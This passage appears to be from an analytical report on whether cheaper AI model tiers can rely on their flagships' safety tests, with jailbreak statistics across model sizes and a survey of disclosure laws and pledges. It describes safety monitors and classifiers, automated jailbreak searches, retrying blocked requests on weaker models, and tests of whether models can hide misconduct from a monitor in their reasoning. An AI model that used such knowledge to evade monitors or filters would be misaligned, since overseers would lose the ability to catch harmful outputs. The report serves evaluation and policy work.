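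With 65 prompts per model, the gaps work out as follows:

| Comparison | Passes out of 65 | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Sol | 52 and 46 | 9.2 points | about 1.2 |
| Sol and Luna | 46 and 38 | 12.3 points | about 1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 and Terra | 52 and 39 | 20.0 points | about 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 and Luna | 52 and 38 | 21.5 points | about 2.7 |

The gap between Luna and the larger Sol in handling gore could easily be due to chance. The test has too few prompts to show that Luna does worse, although 120 would have been nearly enough if the scores had stayed the same. Luna's decline from GPT-5.5 is much harder to explain by chance.

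The decline on gore is probably real, because all three of OpenAI's new models did worse than GPT-5.5 and Terra's drop was almost as large as Luna's. One large drop alone would be weaker evidence, since OpenAI compared the three models with GPT-5.5 in eight categories. Even if nothing had changed, 24 independent comparisons would produce at least one gap of 2.7 standard errors or more about one time in seven.

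The tests on the cheaper models revealed the problem. If OpenAI had tested only Sol, a reader would have seen passes fall from 52 to 46 and could reasonably have dismissed the drop.

The same caution applies where the smaller models did better. The extremism scores are consistent with a set of 53 prompts, of which Sol would have passed 51 and Luna 52. A difference of one prompt is not evidence that Luna is safer. For most categories, the fairest reading is that the test found no difference between the sizes, but a developer can know that only after running the test on each size.

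#### From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6

How a smaller model compares with a larger one can also change from one generation to the next. GPT-5.6 Luna responded safely to 94.6% of the most dangerous biology requests, about the same as Sol's 94.3%. In the next generation, Astra responded safely to 99.8% and GPT-6 Luna to 98.5%. Both did better than the earlier models, but GPT-6 Luna failed about seven times as often as Astra (1.5% against 0.2%).

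The results were similar for hacking requests based on real chats. GPT-5.6 Luna (98.6%) scored about the same as Sol (98.3%), but GPT-6 Luna (95.1%) did worse than both the flagship, Astra (97.0%), and its own predecessor.

These differences appeared even though OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says the company trained the two cheaper models with methods similar to Astra's and gave them the benefit of its advances in alignment. Similar training may well have helped, but nobody could have worked out the size or direction of the gap from the GPT-5.6 scores.

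Some risks are lower in smaller models. OpenAI measured how well its models could follow instructions about their written reasoning, because a model that can control its reasoning might hide misconduct from a monitor. When the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, Sol followed the instructions 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5, while Terra's ability remained as low as that of earlier models. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 almost never succeeded at secretly carrying out a harmful task. These tests measure ability as well as tendency, so a larger model's results are a better substitute for a smaller model's here than in tests of content or carelessness.

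### Different safeguards for Luna

When people use a model through ChatGPT or the API, filters also apply, and these can differ between tiers. OpenAI gave all three GPT-5.6 models a two-stage monitoring system. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches on dangerous biology or hacking. If it does, a second model then reasons about the response and blocks it if it is too risky.

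Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers, new with GPT-5.6, which read patterns in the model's internal activity as it writes. If the patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer and runs a separate check before continuing. The classifiers also help with the first stage of monitoring on Sol and Terra. On Luna, that stage relies only on an updated version of the topic classifiers from GPT-5.5 and earlier models.

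A flag from any one classifier sends a conversation to the second stage, so the extra classifiers on Sol and Terra can only increase the share of dangerous content that gets there. OpenAI published a single set of results for the whole system, which caught 94.8% of the high-risk cases in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. OpenAI does not say in the card whether those figures describe the version on Sol and Terra or the simpler one on Luna, so it is unclear how much the extra classifiers add.

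OpenAI's largest test of the safeguards has the same problem. It used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for jailbreaks that work on many different requests. With the best jailbreak, the model got past the safeguards and completed 10.0% of a set of hacking tasks at first, and none after OpenAI made changes. OpenAI compared these results with Sol's normal performance, so Sol was presumably the model tested. Any changes that relied on activation classifiers do not protect Luna.

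OpenAI says the safeguards differ because it matched them to what each model can do. That is sensible in principle. OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ, and the effort is easier to justify for a model that can do more damage. Anthropic made a similar choice when it gave Haiku 5.5 lighter limits on hacking than it gave its larger models.

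Lighter filters make safety depend more on the model's own training, so testing the small model separately matters more. This was not an obvious problem for GPT-5.6 Luna, which refused dangerous biology requests about as well as Sol. It is a bigger concern for GPT-6 Luna, which has the same safeguards as the older Luna. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, about ten times as many of the high-risk biology attacks worked on GPT-6 Luna as on Astra, so Luna's filters would have to block far more.

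OpenAI also lets ChatGPT and Codex users retry a blocked request on a less capable model, which helps people whose harmless work has set off Sol's filters. Anyone trying to misuse Sol could use the same option, so the weaker models need filters good enough for requests that Sol's filters have stopped. The GPT-5.6 card doesn't name the models that take these requests.

### What independent studies found across sizes

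Outside researchers have compared models of different sizes more systematically than developers have, mostly using small models that anyone can download. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) tested twelve models with up to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size). Each model received 400 harmful requests, first in plain form and then wrapped in published jailbreaks. An automated judge decided whether the model had complied, and a person checked a tenth of the answers.

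| Model | Parameters | Plain requests that succeeded | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not public | 2.0% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not public | 1.8% | 9.4% |

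In both open families, the small models were far easier to jailbreak. Pal did not fully isolate the effect of size, because the models below 8 billion parameters ran locally in compressed form, while the larger ones ran on commercial services with different settings for generating answers. The judge was also less reliable on the models that failed most often. Even when Pal treated every confused answer as harmless, the small models other than Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini failed about 40% of the time, compared with about 16% for the large ones.

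The Gemini pair is the most relevant to cheaper tiers. Pal accessed both models directly through Google with the default settings, so the comparison is cleaner than for Qwen and Llama. On plain requests, the failure rates of Flash and Pro differed by only about one request in 400. With jailbreaks, Flash failed about 40% more often than Pro. That gap of 4 percentage points is only about 1.8 standard errors, so it is suggestive but not conclusive. Even so, it means a developer should not take similar scores on plain requests as proof that two tiers will resist attacks equally well.

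Size is also a poor guide when the models come from different companies. On Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, 25.4% of the jailbreaks succeeded, compared with 41.0% on the much larger Mixtral-8x7B. The earlier findings that Pal reviews are also mixed. HarmBench, a large benchmark, found no link between size and robustness within families of models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. In a family of models distilled from DeepSeek, one type of attack succeeded more often on the larger models, about 33% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters and 55% at 32 billion.

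*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) used 94 questions and found even larger gaps between models in the same family. The attacks never worked on the 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3, but they worked 63% of the time on the 1-billion Gemma and 71% of the time on the 1.7-billion Qwen. It also found that two other models with perfect scores had often returned nothing, which is harmless but doesn't show that they recognised a dangerous request.

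*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite in commercial models. It rewrote harmful requests as poems, and smaller models, including GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, refused more consistently than larger models from the same families. One explanation it offers is that small models fail to understand the request in the poem. If so, the protection may not last, because the next small model will probably understand poetry better.

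#### Models with the same training

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) is evidence against assuming that a developer's tiers fail in the same places because they share most of their training. It compared how vulnerable pairs of models were to each prompt, at sizes of 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters. For the most closely related pairs, the average correlation was between 0.981 and 0.988, where 1 would be a perfect match. Pairs that shared only a training recipe matched less closely at every size. These models are much smaller than commercial ones, so the exact figures may not hold for Luna or Flash. But if two models of the same size and recipe can break on different jailbreaks, a list of attacks that failed on the flagship is weak evidence that they would fail on a smaller tier.

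Distillation does not reliably pass on safety either. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) distilled three small models from larger ones, using harmless instructions. After distillation, attacks succeeded more often on most of the safety benchmarks, and in the worst cases almost three times as often. The study compares each small model with its own earlier state, not with the larger model, so it measures how much safety a small model can lose through distillation. A developer could repair the damage with further safety training, but would need to test the finished model to know whether that had worked.

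Distillation may also turn a teacher model's minor weaknesses into notable failures in the smaller models trained on its responses. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) suggests this happened with OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher, although jailbreaks worked on o1-mini only 3.1% of the time. The study does not establish that the teacher's weaknesses caused the failures, since further training can weaken a model's safety even when the data is harmless.

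### Which results a cheaper tier can inherit

Taken together, this evidence supports a division like the one below.

| Evidence from the larger model | Use for the cheaper tier |
|---|---|
| Content policies, threat models and test designs | Reuse them |
| Costly tests that rule out the highest level of danger | Inherit the result, if the conditions below hold |
| A high risk rating | Adopt it as a precaution, or test the cheaper model to justify a lower one |
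| Content-safety, over-refusal and mental-health scores | Rerun the tests |
| Jailbreak and prompt-injection results | Repeat the known attacks, then search for new ones |
| Carelessness, dishonesty and exceeding instructions | Rerun the tests |
| Tests of outside filters | Rerun them on the tier's own filters |

The tests most worth skipping on a smaller model are the expensive ones, such as trials with people, red-teaming by weapons experts and days-long searches for software flaws. A developer can reasonably apply a larger model's reassuring result on these tests to a cheaper model if the larger model is current and falls well below the threshold, the cheaper one has had no special training in that area, and inexpensive tests of the same skill confirm that it is weaker. OpenAI met most of these conditions when it applied Sol's Critical-level cybersecurity result to Terra and Luna, since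 it had run its hacking challenges on all three.

A developer needs less evidence to apply another model's rating when that rating is "dangerous" than when it is "safe". Anthropic wrote that it could not say with full confidence whether Sonnet 5 can significantly help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon. It applied the matching safeguards anyway, because it already did so for weaker models. If Sonnet 5 didn't need them, the result is some unnecessary filtering. Wrongly rating a model as safe could leave a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs.

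For behaviour tests, by contrast, OpenAI's own practice supports rerunning them even when only the version of a model changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update dated 7 October, came 15 days after the original appendix and again has sections on difficult requests, users under 18, jailbreaks, prompt injection, mental health, factual errors and obeying restrictions. If a new version of Luna needs new results for these, Astra's results can't stand in for them.

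Cost is a poor reason to skip testing the smaller model. Most behaviour tests are automated, and a developer that has tested its flagship already has the prompts, simulated users and graders. The main extra expense is running the small model, which is cheap by design. Reviewing failures by hand takes more work, but a developer can limit that to the tests on which the two models clearly differ.

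## What laws, pledges and outside ratings ask of a cheaper tier

No law or pledge in force in December 2026 requires a developer to publish a safety report on every model it sells. Most of the rules apply only to models that took an enormous amount of computing to train or are among the most capable in the world, and a mini, Haiku or Flash model may not meet either condition. When a rule covers a cheaper model, the developer can usually report on it within a larger document or send the results privately to a regulator.

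| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Would a cheaper tier need its own published safety report? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for all general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | No; test results go to regulators on request |
| EU Code of Practice, for models with systemic risk | Voluntary | Rarely, and then only a summary |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and a shared system card is enough |
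| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | As in California |
| White House pledge, 2023 | Voluntary | Only if it is more powerful than the models already on sale |
| Seoul pledge, 2024 | Voluntary | No |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most powerful. The basic duties, in Article 53, cover Haiku, Flash and Luna. The developer must document how it trained and tested the model, including the results. It must show this file on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must also give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. The main thing it has to publish is a summary of the training data, like the one AIAL found for GPT-5.6 Luna. Article 53 does not require it to publish safety test results.

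Article 55 also requires developers to test models with "systemic risk", including by attacking them, and to reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses no such risk.

The experts who led drafting of the EU's guidance on these stricter duties assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face them. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, they tied systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer could use that definition to argue that a cheaper tier poses no systemic risk because the flagship is more capable, even if the cheaper tier took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

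CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the guidance, called the Code of Practice, as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits companies that sign this chapter to send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk before they put it on the market. One report can cover several models if readers could not understand the work on one without the others.

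The public sees much less. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies should publish a high-level summary of the report when this is needed to reduce risks, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". This exemption suits cheaper tiers well. The developer picks a reference model that has already been fully assessed. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks for the risk in question, create no new ways of causing serious harm, and have no known difference in design or safeguards that would raise the risk. The same claim can excuse a company from hiring independent evaluators, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

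These conditions require stricter reasoning than some published cards contain. Google might have struggled to meet them for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which did much better at machine-learning engineering than the Pro model Google compared it with. OpenAI would have to explain why it does not matter that GPT-5.6 Luna lacks one of Sol's classifiers. But the companies would make these arguments to the AI Office, and customers might never see them. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) similarly criticizes recent laws and pledges for increasingly focusing on disclosure "behind closed doors".

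Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model still counts as the same model after its developer trains it further. If Google made each recent Flash model by training the previous one further, it may only have to update one file for the EU, even though customers see several products.

The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. Models on sale before August 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, have until August 2027 to comply.

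### California and New York

California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring public safety reports. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. Since 1 January 2026 it has applied to "frontier models", which Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

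A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps they took under their own safety frameworks, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of company ratings by a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

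The law lets developers put this information in a system card or model card and does not require a separate document for each model. If GPT-6 Luna is a frontier model, OpenAI's appendix on Luna could therefore satisfy the law.

SB 53's deadline is stricter than company practice in 2025. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to others, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. A public preview would normally count, whatever the developer calls it. If the law had applied in March 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had been above the threshold, Google could not legally have waited 22 days to publish the model's card.

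The required content is narrow, however. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that catastrophic risk means, for example, a model contributing to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage. The term also covers expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human involvement, and models that escape human control. A developer could meet these requirements without reporting how often a model follows instructions hidden in a web page, mishandles a conversation about self-harm or writes hateful text. For a cheaper tier, these results are the least safe to infer from the flagship's.

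The California Legislature wrote in *California SB 53* (2025) that models "behind the frontier", which may fall below the law's threshold, could pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need further legislation. The law also requires a state agency to review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

New York's RAISE Act will add few requirements for cheaper tiers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and its amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amendments align the law with California's and let the state's Department of Financial Services write detailed rules. The department might clarify which small models the law covers.

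New York's final RAISE Act requires the same summaries from large developers as California's SB 53 does. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the two laws now also share a revenue test for large developers, set at more than $500 million in the previous year. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which the Future of Life Institute says also requires independent audits.

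### How a distilled model can fall below a threshold

A developer can use a very large amount of computing to train a flagship and then make a capable small model from it with far less. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and running a finished model takes about two. With invented but plausible numbers, distillation could go like this:

1. The developer trains a flagship with 1 trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. This takes 6 × 10¹² × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations.
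2. It runs the flagship over 10 trillion tokens and records the probabilities the flagship gives to each possible next token. This takes 2 × 10¹² × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²⁵ operations.
3. It trains a new model with 20 billion parameters to reproduce those probabilities. This takes 6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

Whether the small model is above a threshold depends on which steps count:

| Computing counted | Total operations | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above California's 10²⁶? |
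|---|---|---|---|
| Training the small model | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| The same, plus running the flagship | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| The same, plus training the flagship | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The EU's approach is closest to the second row of the table. A recital in the AI Act, a passage that helps readers interpret the Act's articles, counts the computing used for any activity meant to improve a model before release. Its examples include generating synthetic data, so running the flagship to produce training material should count. The recital does not mention the computing used to train the flagship. A developer could also stay below 10²⁵ by using the flagship less. If the flagship generated only 500 billion tokens and the rest of the small model's training data was ordinary text, the total would be about 2.2 × 10²⁴.

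California counts the computing used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications to an existing model. A distilled model is a new network with its own training run, so the first row seems the natural reading. Distillation doesn't change the flagship, though the state could argue that it is a material modification of it. Even if the state also counted the operations used to run the flagship, the small model in this example would be far below 10²⁶ operations.

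If the developer instead makes its cheaper model by training the flagship further, California also counts the computing used to train the flagship, so the cheaper model starts above the threshold. Two models with the same price and abilities can face different legal duties because their developers made them differently. Google's description of how it built Gemini 3 Flash is vague enough to fit either method.

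Outsiders rarely have the information to settle this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that training compute was among the topics companies disclosed least about. It also scored companies on whether they disclosed the models from which their flagship was derived, such as a larger model used for distillation. That was one of four questions about basic model information, and Google and OpenAI earned no points on any of them, according to the project's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

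Under the version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version instead uses California's definition of covered models, which has no such rule for distillation.

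The original rule also had a gap. It would have covered the small model in the example only if regulators counted the cost of running the flagship as well as the cost of training the small model. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, training the small model would cost about $1.7 million, which is below the limit. Adding the cost of running the flagship would bring the total to about $29 million.

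Training compute is a useful threshold because a developer knows the figure before release and it is harder to dispute than a benchmark score. It also covers most new flagship models, where the worst dangers are likely to appear first. But it doesn't measure what a model can do. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Luna as High in both biology and cybersecurity, yet California would not require a transparency report on it if training took fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

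### The White House and Seoul pledges

In July 2023, Google and other leading AI companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on major new public models more powerful than the current state of the art. The reports were meant to contain safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing (quoted in Nolan and Kahn). This list is broader than California's and more useful to someone choosing a cheap model for customer service.

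The pledge rarely applies to a cheaper model, because its developer usually sells a stronger flagship too. Read literally, the pledge doesn't cover a company's flagship either if a competitor sells a better one.

A code of conduct that Google and others accepted after a G7 meeting in October 2023 has looser wording. It commits companies to report publicly on the capabilities and limitations of "advanced AI systems", and a system doesn't have to beat all others to count as one. Haiku or Flash might qualify, but a company could decide that they aren't advanced enough.

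At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies made promises about "frontier" AI, meaning models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. They agreed to be open about how they evaluate safety, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also agreed to give their home governments details they could not publish, and to explain what part outsiders play in assessing risks. They did not promise a public report for each model.

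#### Did Google break its promises?

It is hard to hold a company to these pledges even for a flagship model, as the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro shows. Nolan and Kahn wrote that the White House pledge almost certainly covered the model, since Google called it its most capable yet and said it led common benchmarks. Google denied breaking any commitment.

The White House pledge sets no deadline, so Google could say it kept its word when it published a card in April and a full report in June. But a safety report is most useful when people are deciding whether to use a model, so the delay arguably defeated much of the pledge's purpose. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute compared it to selling a car or plane quickly and looking into its safety later.

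The Seoul promise to explain the role of outsiders is a clearer case. When the reporters asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, Google did not answer at first. It later gave at least part of the explanation, saying the British institute was among those that had tested Gemini 2.5.

Kevin Bankston argued that if companies kept failing to meet their own promises, lawmakers would have to write mandatory transparency rules. California did so five months later and set the deadline that the White House pledge lacks. The new laws may also have weakened that pledge, because the companies meant to keep it only until regulation covered much the same issues. A company could now claim that regulation does, although the laws don't require the reporting on bias and ordinary limitations that the company had promised.

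Companies have also revised other promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to weaken before governments have built a lasting replacement. The article mainly covers promises to pause development if models become too dangerous, not reports on individual models, but it gives another reason not to rely on a pledge to make companies document their cheaper tiers.

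### What the outside ratings measure

Two well-known ratings compare how AI companies handle transparency and safety. Each judges a company largely by one model.

Wan and colleagues published the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index in December 2025. Its 100 yes-or-no indicators cover the data, computing and other resources behind a model (34), the model itself (30), and its distribution and use (36). Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers gathered public information on another six. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then respond and disclose more, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average. The average final score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, although the indicators had also become harder to meet.

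For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. The institute then averaged their grades. The experts could decide how much weight to give each indicator within an area, so the results reflect their judgement more than a fixed formula.

A dash in the table means that the index did not rate the company.

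| Company | Model in the transparency index | Score out of 100 | Model in the safety index | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | GPT-5.5 | C |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | Claude Opus 4.7 | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | C |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | Muse Spark | D+ |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | Grok 4.1 | F |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | V4 | F |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | Qwen 3.5 Max | D− |
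| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 | Mistral Large 3 | F |
| Z.ai | – | – | GLM 5 | D− |
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | – | – |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | – | – |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba-1.6 | 66 | – | – |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | – | – |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | – | – |

Some names in the transparency index refer to whole families. "Gemini 2.5" could mean Pro, Flash or Flash-Lite. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), which collects the reports behind the scores, also lists only the family name. "Claude 4" did not include a Haiku model in May 2025, when the researchers and companies agreed on the flagship models.

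A company can therefore do well in either index while leaving its cheaper tiers undocumented. OpenAI was close to this position in May 2025. It had published a system card for o3, the model the researchers chose, but not for GPT-4.1 mini, which it had just given to free ChatGPT users. The missing card was irrelevant to the questions about o3's risks.

The safety index has the same limitation in the parts most relevant here. Its section on risk assessment covers companies' "current flagship models", and its safety benchmarks also use flagships. Google received a C+ for risk assessment, the same as OpenAI and Anthropic, although its model cards were somewhat less detailed. Because that grade is based on flagships, it is not evidence about the thinner Flash cards.

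Other parts of the safety index, such as those on safety frameworks and whistleblower protection, concern the whole company. A cheaper tier could affect the grade through the indicator for major safety incidents. Haiku 4.5's false tip to the Philadelphia police might count there in a future edition. But the company would then lose marks for harm or a near miss, not for failing to publish test results beforehand.

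Judging companies by their flagships saves raters a lot of work. The transparency index took its team a year even though it scored only one model per company. The flagship is also the model most likely to cause a catastrophe. But the researchers chose each flagship partly for its effect on society, and by that standard the default model for free users could sometimes be the better choice.

An easier remedy would be to add an indicator for whether the company published safety results for every model it sells by the day of that model's release. Researchers could check this by comparing the company's price list with the dates on its model cards. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns developers' safety documents into trading cards, already reviews the evidence model by model, and its first set includes Gemini 3.8 Flash.
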